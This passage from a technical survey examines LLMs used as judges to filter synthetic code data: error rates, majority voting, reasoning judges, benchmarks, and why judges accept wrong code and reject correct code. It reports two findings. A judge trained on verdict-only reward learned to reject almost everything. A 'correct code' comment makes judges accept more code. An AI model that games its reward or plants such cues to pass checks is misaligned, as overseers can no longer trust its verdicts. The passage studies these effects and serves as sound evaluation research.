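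The WaveCoder project combined example cases with step-by-step reasoning. One model generated instruction data from open-source code, and GPT-4, which the project calls the discriminator, analysed each item and classed it as valid or invalid. According to Chen and colleagues, the resulting dataset has 19,915 items covering code summarization, generation, translation and repair. An item can therefore be invalid even if its code works, for instance if a summary misdescribes the code.

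The survey gives no error rates for the discriminator. WaveCoder's main results are the benchmark scores of models trained on the finished dataset. These scores depend on the source code and the generator as well as the discriminator, so they can't show how often GPT-4 judged correctly or whether the example cases helped it.

### What the criteria ask for

A judge prompted to accept only code that is both correct and elegant will reject some code that works. Suppose a judge has a false-accept rate of 20% and a false-reject rate of 10%, and a new requirement for elegance removes 15% of the correct solutions and 15% of the wrong solutions it would have accepted. The false-accept rate falls to 17% and the false-reject rate rises to 23.5%. The judge still accepts correct solutions at 4.5 times the rate of wrong ones, so the filter keeps less data without making it purer. Style criteria improve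 purity only if wrong code fails them more often than correct code does.

The prompt also needs an explicit rule about efficiency. A judge whose prompt doesn't mention speed could accept a slow program that gives the right output, which would count as a mistake on a benchmark with a time limit, like CodeJudge-Eval.

When one verdict covers several criteria, the builder can't tell which one caused a No, and the judge may accept code with a doubtful result because it is elegant. Separate scores avoid the first problem and probably reduce the second. They also let the builder compare the correctness score alone with test results, and keep correct but clumsy code if the dataset needs it. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data science code, used GPT-5.4 to rate each candidate problem from 1 to 3 on four qualities, including the clarity of the task and the correctness of the program that generates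 its inputs, and dropped any problem that scored 1 on any of them.

Requiring an example to pass every criterion can discard a lot of good data, because each criterion can wrongly reject some of it. If each of four criteria wrongly failed 5% of the good examples, independently of the others, the filter would lose 18.5% of them. Meta's filter had only two criteria, correctness and style, but requiring both initially lowered the trained model's benchmark scores. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes this mainly to the filter removing too many examples with challenging prompts.

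When a filter combines many qualities into one score, good naming can make up for a bug. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025) describes a filter in which Llama 3.3 70B scored Python code from 0 to 10 on ten criteria, such as readability and naming, and the researchers dropped everything below 6. Models trained on the remaining code scored less than one point higher on HumanEval than models trained on code filtered with a linter, a conventional program that checks code against fixed rules.

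Judges don't always follow the stated criteria either. Crupi and colleagues (2025) asked only about correctness, but the judge rejected some correct code for other reasons. The criteria can also draw attention away from bugs. *DevBench* (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings of 450 code completions with those of three experienced programmers. The two sets of ratings differed by more than two points out of ten in 50 cases. In some of these, the judge gave plausible but buggy completions too high a score, and in 12 cases it rewarded extra code that nobody had asked for. The paper links both problems to the judge rating relevance and helpfulness without running the code.

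### Three votes instead of one

If a judge samples its words at random, as the one in Genetic-Instruct does, a builder can ask for several verdicts on the same pair and take the majority. Suppose that each verdict on a wrong program has a 20% chance of being a false accept. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least two of three verdicts are wrong is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104,

or 10.4%. If the three verdicts are always identical, it is still 20%, and the builder has paid for two useless calls.

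The builder could also keep a pair only if all three verdicts are Yes. The table shows both rules for a judge with a false-reject rate of 10%.

| Rule | False-accept rate | False-reject rate |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 20% | 10% |
| Two of three, independent errors | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Three of three, independent errors | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Either rule, identical verdicts | 20% | 10% |

Real judges probably fall in between, because some bugs are easier to miss than others. Suppose the judge has a 5% chance of accepting each of four fifths of the wrong programs, and an 80% chance of accepting each of the rest. The average is again 20%, but a majority of three lowers it only to 18.5%. Voting lowers the false-accept rate from 5% to 0.7% in the first group but raises it from 80% to 90% in the second. With very many votes, the overall rate would return to 20%, because the judge would reject every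 program in the first group and accept every one in the second. Requiring all three verdicts to be Yes would lower the rate to about 10% but increase false rejects.

Majumdar and colleagues did use repeated verdicts in another part of their pipeline. To find questions that paraphrase benchmark problems, they showed a model each pair of questions in both orders and removed the synthetic question if the model judged the pair a match in either order. The same rule for the code judge would reject a solution if any verdict was No.

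The reverse rule, accepting a pair after any Yes, is risky, and a pipeline can end up using it by accident. Meta's strict filter removed too many hard problems, so the team revised some of the answers to the most challenging ones until they met the judge's criteria. Revision may fix a bug, but if it doesn't, each new attempt gives the wrong code another chance to be accepted. If the verdicts are independent and the judge accepts wrong code 20% of the time, wrong code has a 49% chance of getting at least one Yes in three attempts.

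Votes from different models may be more independent than repeated votes from one model. *CodeMMLU* (2024) filtered programming questions by averaging scores from GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 8x7B, with a separate cutoff for each criterion. But Kim and colleagues found that different models also tend to make the same mistakes, so using three models will usually help less than it would if their errors were independent.

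### How often verdicts change

A builder can find out whether voting is worthwhile by having the model judge a sample of wrong programs twice. The two verdicts would agree 68% of the time in the independent case above, 86% in the mixed case and 100% in the identical case. High agreement means that voting would change little, but it doesn't show that the judge is accurate, since a judge that always answers Yes would also give the same verdict both times.

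The studies of code judges covered so far measure this agreement only indirectly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's false-reject rate on HumanEval differed by ten points between Jin and Chen's two runs of the same prompt, so at least a tenth of its verdicts on correct programs changed. The share may be higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

Verdicts can also change when someone rewrites the code without altering what it does, as GPT-4-turbo's often did in the 2025 study by Crupi and colleagues. Repeated verdicts on the original code wouldn't reveal this instability. Voting over several rewritten versions might, though each rewrite could introduce a bug.

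A judge that gives a direct verdict doesn't need repeated sampling, because the probability it assigns to Yes shows how often it would give that answer. In 2026, Crupi and colleagues tested this kind of confidence score on their trained judges. When they ignored verdicts with confidence below 90%, more than 80% of the solutions that Llama 3.2 3B accepted were correct, and about 90% of those it rejected were wrong. The cutoff left 25% of solutions without a verdict from Llama, compared with 21% for Gemma-3 4B and 7% for Qwen2.5 Coder 3B. A builder could drop the solutions without a verdict or send them to a stronger judge.

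This shortcut works less well for a judge that reasons before giving its verdict. The probability of a Yes then depends on the reasoning the judge has just written, and another run might produce different reasoning and a confident No.

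## Models trained to reason as judges

In the prompt experiments so far, most judges reasoned only because the prompt told them to. An ordinary model given this instruction writes the kind of explanation found in its training data and seldom goes back to fix a bad step. A reasoning model has had further training, mostly on problems with checkable answers, such as maths and programming exercises. This training rewards reasoning that ends in a right answer, so the model learns to do things like recheck steps and drop approaches that aren't working. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, point out that this teaches models to solve problems, not to judge other models' solutions, so the skill may or may not carry over.

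A reasoning model might catch bugs that a judge limited to a short answer would miss. Suppose an instruction asks for the second-largest distinct number in a list, and the code sorts the list and returns the second-to-last element. On the list 3, 5, 5, this plausible-looking code returns 5 instead of 3. A judge can find the bug by picking an input with a repeated maximum and tracing the code on it, or by writing its own solution and looking for inputs on which the two programs differ. Either method takes more than the 30 words that the Genetic-Instruct prompt allows, but a reasoning model can do this work before it starts its 30-word answer.

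These methods can also produce false rejects. Chen and colleagues found that models writing tests without reasoning are good at choosing inputs that expose bugs but bad at working out the correct outputs. With the expected outputs corrected, the tests caught 94% of wrong solutions. Reasoning only partly fixed the test writing, helping a Claude Opus model but not GPT-5.1. A judge that works out the wrong expected output in the same way will reject correct code for not matching it.

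### JudgeBench and CodeJudgeBench

Most of the evidence on reasoning judges comes from pairs of answers. To build the benchmark *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one to the same question. The judge compares each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time, and gets no credit if it contradicts itself. Of the 350 pairs, 42 are solutions to problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems that its maintainers keep updating so that models are less likely to have seen them in training.

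GPT-4o judged 25 of these 42 pairs correctly, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 judged 39. OpenAI's o3-mini, which lets the user set how much it reasons, got 35 right at the low setting, 39 at medium and all 42 at high. The o3-mini comparison is useful because the model stays the same, although the low and high settings differ by only seven pairs.

*CodeJudgeBench* applies the same idea to 5,352 pairs and 26 judges. In 2,103 pairs, the judge chooses between two solutions to a problem. In 2,409 it chooses between two repairs of a broken program, and in 840 between two unit tests, one of which expects the wrong output. Strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the answers, and LiveCodeBench's tests determined which solutions and repairs were correct. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and its accuracy is the average of the two. Guessing would score 50%. The table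 shows seven of the judges.

| Judge | Reasoning model | Solutions, easy | Solutions, medium | Solutions, hard | Average of the three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 98.9% | 90.0% | 62.2% | 82.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | yes | 98.6% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 79.9% |
| QwQ-32B | yes | 99.1% | 89.7% | 49.3% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 93.5% | 78.1% | 47.8% | 65.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 72.6% | 61.8% | 43.9% | 59.1% |
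| Self-Taught 70B | no | 72.1% | 60.6% | 42.9% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | no | 62.3% | 56.5% | 43.4% | 54.8% |

Every reasoning model had a higher average than every other judge. The other judges, including models trained specifically to judge, such as Self-Taught 70B, all averaged below 60%.

General-purpose models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet were prompted to write a reference answer before making the comparison, so they also did some reasoning first. The benchmark therefore compares trained reasoning with prompted chain of thought, which did little better than guessing. But most of the reasoning models were also newer and better at programming. A closer comparison is between Qwen2.5 Coder 32B, which averaged 57.2%, and a model of the same size and family that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by R1, which averaged 67.7%.

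Part of the drop from easy to hard pairs comes from how the researchers defined difficulty. They counted how many of the strongest judges got a pair right, so these judges were bound to do well on the easy pairs and badly on the hard ones. Some of the drop would appear even if every pair were equally difficult and the judges made random mistakes. But random mistakes can't explain why the weaker judges scored about 43% on hard solutions, worse than guessing. In many of these pairs, the wrong program probably looks better than the correct one, and it misled both weak and strong judges.

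Swapping the order of the two answers changed accuracy by up to 14 points. Qwen3-32B judged solutions more accurately when the correct one came first, but repairs more accurately when the correct one came second. A filter avoids this problem because it shows the judge only one program, but changes this large suggest that many of the choices were close to arbitrary. Removing comments from the code lowered the average accuracy of twelve judges only slightly, from 70.3% to 69.3%.

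### What pairs can tell us about a filter

The signal detection model used earlier can show how much easier it is to choose between two programs than to accept or reject one. If the judge picks the program that looks more correct, then

share of pairs judged correctly = Φ(d′ / √2),

where Φ is the inverse of z and converts standard deviations back into a share. The √2 appears because the difference between two impressions varies more than a single impression does.

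Gemini 2.5 Pro's 82% accuracy on pairs of solutions corresponds to a d′ of 1.3. A judge with that d′ and a threshold halfway between correct and wrong code would have false-accept and false-reject rates of about 26% each, and an acceptance ratio of 2.9. The same calculation gives error rates of about 5% on the easy pairs and 41% on the hard ones. The real rates for judging one program at a time would probably be higher, because a pair also shows the judge where the programs differ and therefore where to look for a bug.

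In *CodeJudgeBench*, ten reasoning models also scored programs one at a time, from 1 to 5. The programs came in pairs of one correct and one wrong, and 37% to 60% of the pairs tied, depending on the judge. These ties put a lower limit on a filter's errors. A filter that accepts every program above some score makes exactly one mistake on a tied pair, because it treats both programs alike, and at least one if the wrong program scores higher. The average number of mistakes per pair is the false-accept rate plus the false-reject rate.

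QwQ-32B gave both programs the same score in 46.6% of pairs and scored the wrong program higher in 7.3%. Its rates of accepting wrong programs and rejecting correct ones must therefore add up to at least 54%, whatever the cutoff. For Qwen3-32B, the minimum is 61%. A Yes-or-No question might work better than a cutoff on a five-point scale. These problems are also harder than a typical synthetic exercise, because the benchmark dropped any problem that a generator always solved. Still, models that were right on about three quarters of pairs could be poor filters for the same programs.

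### The same model with reasoning on and off

Some recent models let the user switch reasoning off, so the same judge can be tested with and without it, with little else changed. Zhang and colleagues did this with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks of paired answers. Reasoning helped most in maths and coding. It helped little on safety and knowledge questions, and sometimes hurt. In the individual cases they read, reasoning went wrong when the judge widened the question and brought in irrelevant considerations. This resembles the speculation about missing input checks in CoCoA's most detailed descriptions.

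*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that reasoning improved the scores of small Qwen3 models by about 10 points and used less than twice the computation. Adding few-shot examples to the non-reasoning versions brought only modest gains and used more than eight times the computation. With a fixed amount of computation, turning on reasoning would therefore probably help more than adding examples.

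Reasoning also makes newer models more accurate judges. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested GPT-5.6 on JudgeBench, and its accuracy rose from 84.4% without reasoning to 93.1% with it. The much smaller Qwen3.5-4B rose from 65.6% to 84.0%, about the same as GPT-5.6 without reasoning. However, only 12% of the response pairs tested are code.

Subramanian also has evidence about what reasoning contributes, from 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each possible answer without writing any text. On their own they scored between 67% and 85% on JudgeBench. GPT-5.6 then reasoned about each question and wrote a short reference answer, so the decision models only had to check whether a response agreed with it. Eleven of them now scored between 90% and 93%, about the same as GPT-5.6 judging with reasoning. Much of the benefit of reasoning therefore seems to come from having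 solved the problem. Checking against a reference answer is less useful for code, because two correct programs may share almost no lines and the judge has to work out whether they behave the same way.

These comparisons with reasoning on and off make it likely that reasoning helps models tell correct code from incorrect code. However, none of them reports false accepts and false rejects for single programs, so they can't show which of the two errors reasoning mainly removes.

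### Error rates on single programs

Both error rates are available for several 2026 models, though only with reasoning. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 900 C++ programs that five models and five human competitors wrote for 39 problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad contests. The easy tier comes from the two lower divisions of the contest and the hard tier from the upper ones. A third of the programs in each tier pass the official tests.

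The judges in the table below saw only the problem statement and the code and could not run anything. A judge that rejected a program also had to write a diagnosis and a short script that produces an input on which the program fails. The researchers then ran the script to check whether the program failed.

Deng and colleagues published the purity of the accepted programs and the share of correct programs accepted. With two wrong programs for every correct one, these figures determine both error rates:

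a = (1 − r)(1 − purity) / (2 × purity).

Each cell in the second and third columns gives the false-accept rate, then the false-reject rate.

| Judge | Easy tier | Hard tier | Wrong hard programs with a working counterexample | Output cost per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.7% / 3.3% | 3.8% / 19.5% | 92% | $0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.4% / 5.6% | 2.9% / 32.4% | 88% | $1.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.2% / 9.3% | 13.6% / 24.3% | 71% | $0.07 |
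| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% / 26.3% | 24.8% / 49.7% | 37% | $0.0007 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 24.5% / 48.9% | 13.5% / 75.4% | 22% | $0.001 |

GPT-5.5's acceptance ratio is about 14 on the easy tier and 21 on the hard one. If 70% of a dataset were correct and the easy-tier rates applied, filtering with GPT-5.5 would keep 70% of the pairs, and 97% of those would be correct. The same calculation with GPT-4-turbo's rates for Java showed that 77% of the kept pairs would be correct. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 already have successors, which may do better.

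The counterexamples show that the strongest judges mostly rejected wrong programs because they had found a real bug. GPT-5.5 rejected 96% of the wrong hard programs and produced a failing input for 92% of them. Qwen3.6-35B rejected most programs whether or not they were correct. It rejected 87% of the wrong ones but found a failing input for only 22%, and it also rejected three quarters of the correct ones.

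Long reasoning alone doesn't make a model a reliable judge. Qwen3.6-35B wrote about 11,000 tokens per program, while GPT-5.5 wrote 4,500 on the easy tier and 9,400 on the hard tier.

GPT-5.5's rates may not hold for a synthetic dataset, whose instructions may be vaguer than contest problems, which state exactly what a program must do. Requiring a counterexample may also have made the judges more careful than a Yes-or-No prompt would have. The newer GPT-6 Sol accepted far more of the wrong code in Li's repository patches.

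Deng and colleagues also tested the judges on 1,046 programs that passed all of another contest site's original tests but failed on an input that a user found later. GPT-5.5 rejected 90% of these and Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 76%. But the set contains no correct programs, so a judge that rejects nearly everything also does well, and Qwen3.6-35B rejected 88%.

### Hard problems and strong generators

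All five judges in the table rejected more correct code on the hard tier. GPT-5.5's false accepts also fell, so it became stricter, but it got worse at telling correct code from wrong code (d′ fell from 3.3 to 2.6).

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found a similar pattern outside code. They had 15 models reason about answers to maths, knowledge and logic questions and judge each one correct or incorrect. The judges rejected more of the correct answers as the questions got harder. They tended to solve the question themselves and compare the two answers, but their own solutions to hard questions were often wrong. In the hard group, 39% of the false rejects contained a wrong solution by the judge.

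Difficulty had no consistent effect on false accepts for ordinary models in that study. Two Qwen3 reasoning models accepted fewer wrong answers on easier questions, and Li found the same with repository patches. In the contest data, however, four of the five judges made fewer false accepts on the hard tier. The direction of the effect may depend on what a judge does when it can't decide. Most of the contest judges seem to have answered No when in doubt, even though they had to support every No with a failing input.

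The strength of the generator matters more for false accepts. In maths, the judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but 83% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues compared the generators only on questions that all of them had sometimes got wrong, so differences in question difficulty don't explain the gap. Weak models' wrong solutions often contain contradictions or arithmetic slips, while those by strong models tend to follow consistently from one early mistake. Judges trained to reason also missed a larger share of the strong generators' errors than of the weak ones'.

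The pairs in *CodeJudgeBench* show the same pattern. Twelve judges averaged 79.5% accuracy on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62.1% on those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two sets also contain different problems, because each includes only problems that its generator sometimes failed, and Gemini's were probably harder.

A judge may have particular trouble with its own answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on JudgeBench's original pairs, which GPT-4o had written. On a second set, which Tan and colleagues built from Claude's answers, Claude scored 44.8%, while GPT-4o fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%.

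### Can a judge assess problems that it can't solve?

Zhou and colleagues found that better solvers were, on average, better judges, as expected if judges work by solving the problem and comparing answers. The link was strongest for questions of medium difficulty. On hard questions, greater solving ability improved judging little. On easy questions, two judges that solved nearly everything could still differ by about 10 points in judging accuracy, because one was better at spotting subtle mistakes in another model's reasoning.

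The link looks weaker for code. Tan and colleagues had four models both solve the JudgeBench problems and judge the pairs. Programming was the only category in which all four solved more problems than they judged correctly.

| Model | Programming problems solved | Programming pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 67% | 50% |
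| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64% | 26% |

The scoring rule makes the models look worse at judging than they are, since a judge that always prefers the first answer scores zero. But the same rule applied to maths, where all four models judged answers better than they solved problems. A model can apparently write a working program without being good at finding the fault in someone else's. None of the four is a reasoning model, and the gap between writing and judging code may be smaller for models that can trace code reliably.

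A builder still has good reason to distrust a judge's verdicts on types of problems the judge can't solve, because it has no reliable answer to compare with. A builder who has tests for a sample of problems could identify these types by having the judge solve the sample first.

### Training a model specifically to judge

Further training on judging doesn't always help a reasoning model. The RM-R1 judges tested in *CodeJudgeBench* are reasoning models that were further trained to compare answers. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 62.6%, down from 67.7% before that training, and the 14-billion-parameter version also dropped slightly. *CodeJudgeBench* attributes the declines to training data with too little code and too much about general human preferences.

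Deng and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-35B to judge programs, giving it a sandbox for running code. They first rewarded it only for correct verdicts. Since 85% of the training programs were wrong, the model could earn a high reward by rejecting nearly everything. It almost stopped running code, and its accuracy on separate test programs stayed between 56% and 58%. They then reserved most of the reward for rejections that came with a working counterexample, and the model improved substantially.

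An extra penalty for accepting wrong programs cut the false-accept rate on the hard tier from about 11% to 7% but raised the false-reject rate from 23% to 37%. Because d′ did not improve, the penalty only moved the threshold, as prompt changes often do.

### What a verdict costs

The cost of a reasoning judge depends heavily on the task and on how much the judge writes. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, paid about $12 per 1,000 verdicts for GPT-6 Astra at a low reasoning setting, with a median wait of 1.9 seconds. At that price, judging the 7.5 million pairs in the Genetic-Instruct dataset would cost about $90,000. At GPT-5.5's average of $0.29 per contest program, it would cost about $2.2 million. The second estimate is probably too high, because short exercises should need less reasoning than contest programs and a filter doesn't need counterexamples.

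Open models are cheaper per token but can be slow on modest hardware. In Subramanian's tests, Qwen3.5-4B with reasoning took a median of 117 seconds per verdict on a laptop.

One way to save money is to use a cheap judge first and send only its uncertain verdicts to a reasoning model. Li and colleagues tried this with Jev, a decision model that costs less than 1/200 as much as GPT-6 Astra. Jev did nearly as well as GPT-6 when it could read the verdict directly from the text, for instance when checking an answer against supplied evidence. It was 7 to 28 points worse when it had to work the verdict out, as with code, maths and logic puzzles. On ordinary preference questions, the combined system sent 25% of the pairs to the reasoning model and closely matched GPT-6's accuracy at 27% of the cost. It had to send 65% on JudgeBench, and on two further sets of correctness questions it sent 74% and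 saved only a quarter of the cost. Savings from filtering code should be closer to those on the correctness questions.

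## Why judges accept wrong code and reject correct code

Error rates show how often a judge is wrong but not why, and anyone who wants to improve a filter needs to know both. The explanations a model gives for its wrong verdicts are imperfect evidence of the causes, because they are also generated text and may not describe what led to the verdict. Experiments that change one feature of the code and check whether the verdict changes are better evidence, but they can test only a few possible causes.

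### The faults that judges find in correct code

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 false rejects by the main reason in the judge's explanation. Four reasons account for 87.2% of them. The table gives an invented example of each, for a correct function that returns the average of a list of numbers.

| Reason for rejecting the code | Share | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted logic error | 48.2% | The calculation lacks a step (the judge names no input that gives a wrong result) |
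| Invented requirement | 14.1% | The function should round to two decimals (the task never asks for this) |
| Nonexistent boundary error | 13.2% | The loop skips the last number (it doesn't) |
| Misread specification | 11.7% | The function should return the median |

A logic error was the most common reason all five models gave for rejecting correct code. This category is the least informative, since the judge often writes that the algorithm is wrong without giving a case where it fails. In these experiments, the judge gave its explanation after its verdict. Once it has answered No, it has to write some fault, and if the code has none, a vague claim about the logic may be the easiest to produce.

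Complaints about style, speed and numerical precision were rare. But the longest prompt included an instruction to ignore indentation errors and missing type hints, and none of these prompts covered elegance. The Genetic-Instruct prompt does, so its judge probably rejects more code for style.

The shares are approximate. Jin and Chen don't state whether people or a model did the sorting, and their categories overlap. For example, a complaint about empty lists could fall under either invented requirements or too much concern with edge cases.

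One recommendation is to make the judge cite the requirement that the code violates and give an input on which the code fails. These demands catch different mistakes. A judge can't produce a failing input for a boundary error that doesn't exist. If it invents a requirement, it can produce an input for which the code doesn't meet it, but it can't quote that requirement from the instruction.

Crupi and colleagues (2025) read a sample of 15 false rejects and 15 false accepts for each of their eight judges and labelled the causes by hand. The most common cause of false rejects, at 33%, was hallucination, where the judge criticised statements that weren't in the function or reported that a requirement was missing when the code met it. In another 19% of false rejects, the judge misunderstood what a statement does. Less common causes included unfamiliar code from elsewhere in the project and objections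 to things like efficiency.

These judges reasoned before giving a verdict, so the faults they hallucinated are not just justifications added afterward. A developer could easily catch some of these faults by requiring the judge to quote the line it considers faulty and using a script to check that the line exists.

### The bugs that judges miss

Explanations reveal less about false accepts, because a judge that overlooks a bug doesn't write about it. Crupi and colleagues had to work out what each judge had missed, and found three main causes:

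- In 37% of the false accepts, the judge failed to notice wrong behaviour, such as a missing check for null values that the description explicitly asked for.
- In 32%, a correct solution had to use particular objects or other code elements that the judge didn't know were needed.
- In 27%, the description was ambiguous.

The judge clearly misread the code in only 37% of these cases. In most of the others, it lacked information that longer reasoning would not have supplied. Missing project context should matter less in a dataset of self-contained exercises, but ambiguity may matter just as much, since a model writes the instructions. A solution that follows one reasonable reading of an ambiguous instruction can still be a good training example, even if it fails tests written for another reading.

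The sample gives equal weight to all eight judges, including small models whose verdicts were almost worthless. A stronger judge would probably detect more of the wrong behaviour, so missing information would cause a larger share of its false accepts.

Jin and Chen labelled every buggy program with one of six bug types, such as a wrong operator or a wrong value, but they don't report a false-accept rate for each type, so their results don't show which types are hardest to detect. The rates do differ between benchmarks. When asked for only a verdict, Mistral Small accepted 40% of the buggy algorithms in QuixBugs (16 of 40) but only 6.7% of the buggy HumanEval programs. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 22.5% (9 of 40) and 8.5%. Patel and colleagues observed that descriptions of code often omit a wrong comparison sign, which suggests that small changes are easy to miss.

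### Following a bug through a short function

One of Jin and Chen's buggy programs, count_Digit, is supposed to count the digits in a number. They print a judge's explanation of the bug but not the program itself. The loop condition quoted in the explanation suggests a function like this:

```python
def count_Digit(n):
    count = 0
    while n != 12:
        n = n // 10
        count = count + 1
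    return count
```

The function sets a counter to zero and repeats two steps while n is not 12. It divides n by 10 and drops the remainder, which removes the last digit, and then adds one to the counter. When the loop ends, the function returns the counter. The bug is the number 12, which should be 0 so that the loop continues until no digits are left.

A judge has to follow n through the loop to see what the bug does. Starting from 12345, n becomes 1234, then 123, then 12, and the loop stops, so the function returns 3 instead of 5. Starting from 4123459, n becomes 412345, 41234, 4123, 412, 41, 4 and then 0. Dividing 0 by 10 gives 0 again, so n never reaches 12 and the function never finishes. For positive numbers, it finishes only if the number begins with 12.

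A judge could reject this function without tracing it, because the 12 looks out of place. The corrected version, with 0 in place of 12, is a harder test. It works for every positive number, but for the input 0 the loop never runs and the function returns 0, although 0 has one digit. It also never finishes for negative numbers, because Python's integer division rounds down, so −1 divided by 10 gives −1 again. A judge would notice these problems only if it tried such inputs.

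Whether they are bugs depends on what "a number" means in the instruction. In some of the 4,190 false rejects, the judge could likewise have had a reasonable objection to code that the benchmark counts as correct.

### Correct verdicts with the wrong diagnosis

The judge in this example rightly rejected the function. It identified the faulty condition and wrote that the loop should continue until the number reaches 0. It then claimed that the loop also stops too early for 4123459, but in the version above it never stops.

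Jin and Chen scored this explanation as right about the symptom (incorrect output) but wrong about the bug type. The judge called it missing logic, while the correct label was misuse of a value. They made the same comparison for all the buggy programs that judges correctly rejected under the longest prompt. Depending on the model and benchmark, the explanations matched the symptom in 91% to 100% of cases but the bug type in only 38% to 75%.

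Missing logic was the easiest type of error to diagnose, with 81% of explanations matching the label, compared with about 47% for wrong operators. For unnecessary logic, 55% of explanations named a different type.

These figures probably overstate how much better judges are at identifying symptoms than bug types. There are only a few kinds of symptom, so a judge can often match the label just by writing that the result will be wrong. The bug-type score is harsher. As count_Digit shows, a judge can find the faulty line, suggest the right repair and still get no credit. GPT-4o assigned all these labels, including those for its own explanations.

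*Beyond True or False* (2026) reports that models' correct verdicts about security vulnerabilities are often based on flawed reasoning.

If a judge rejects an incorrect program for the wrong reason, the mistake doesn't directly harm the filter, because the program should be dropped anyway. The wrong diagnosis matters more if someone uses the judge's explanations to repair rejected code. It can also be a sign that the judge rejects code on general suspicion, in which case it will reject a lot of correct code too.

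### Explanations that contradict the verdict

The table compares GPT-4o's contradictions, described earlier, with those of three other judges. GPT-4o checked the explanations of all four.

| Judge | Contradictions | Most common kind |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61 | No, with a favourable explanation (93%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 147 | Yes, with a stated defect (88%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | Yes, with a stated defect (73%) |
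| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 158 | Yes, with a stated defect (72%) |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet's contradictions were more evenly split. GPT-4o found fewer contradictions in its own explanations than in those of the other three models in the table, possibly in part because it judges its own writing more leniently.

The verdict contradicted the explanation in only about 2% to 5% of each model's responses. A No with a favourable explanation may discard a good pair, while a Yes with a stated defect may let a bug into the dataset. A filter script that reads only the verdict would miss both. A builder could recheck accepted pairs whose explanations mention a defect, but it's unclear how much this would help, because Jin and Chen don't report how many of the stated defects were real.

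Asking for a repair as well as an explanation didn't reliably make the explanations more consistent with the verdicts. On MBPP, the number of explanations that contradicted the verdict or were too unclear to support it fell from 141 to 97 for Gemini but rose from 60 to 89 for Claude.

### Comments, variable names and claims of correctness

Judges also respond to features that don't affect what the code does. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) collected human-written solutions to beginner programming contests in five languages, with 200 correct and 200 wrong programs per language. They removed all comments, then made one irrelevant change at a time, and gave the judges a chain-of-thought prompt.

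The table shows their results for Python. Each cell gives the false-accept rate, then the false-reject rate, in percent.

| Change to the code | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9 / 15.3 | 36.5 / 20.3 | 19.3 / 35.8 | 16.5 / 51.0 |
| Comment reading "correct code" | 49.0 / 7.8 | 48.2 / 11.9 | 34.7 / 17.2 | 41.9 / 16.7 |
| Comment suggesting an expert author | 39.2 / 15.4 | 39.8 / 18.7 | 18.7 / 36.8 | 16.5 / 53.8 |
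| Comment suggesting a beginner | 29.0 / 20.4 | 32.2 / 24.0 | 13.2 / 46.8 | 15.1 / 50.5 |
| Comments describing a different task | 17.5 / 39.5 | 23.5 / 31.2 | 14.5 / 51.3 | 7.0 / 75.5 |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 44.6 / 12.7 | 48.2 / 15.7 | 31.0 / 27.0 | 18.1 / 50.0 |
| One unused function | 32.8 / 22.3 | 43.2 / 18.4 | 19.8 / 39.3 | 17.2 / 55.6 |

Adding a comment with the words "correct code" made every judge accept more programs, both correct and wrong. GPT-4o's d′ was about 1.4 with or without the comment, so the comment changed only its threshold for accepting programs. The effect on a filter can still be large. If 70% of a dataset were correct, Llama 3.1 70B would keep 39% of the unchanged programs, and 87% of those would be correct. If every program carried the comment, the model would keep 71%, and 82% of those would be correct.

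Comments that described a different task had the opposite effect, apparently because judges took them as evidence that the code solved the wrong problem. In synthetic data, a comment is more likely to repeat the instruction, which could make wrong code look right. Moon and colleagues didn't test this, but inaccurate comments misled GPT-4o-mini in the example from Patel and colleagues.

Meaningless variable names usually made judges more lenient. In a test with Gemini, one-letter names made the judge stricter, but random names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and this effect grew with length. Unused code also had a stronger effect in larger amounts. With eight unused functions, Gemini's false-accept rate rose to 53% and its false-reject rate fell to 11%. Moon and colleagues suggest that the judge may treat long names and extra code as signs of sophistication, but their experiments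 don't establish the cause.

*On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) also found that changing the names in a program can change a model's conclusions about it, even when the program's behaviour stays the same. It describes names as useful clues that can be wrong.

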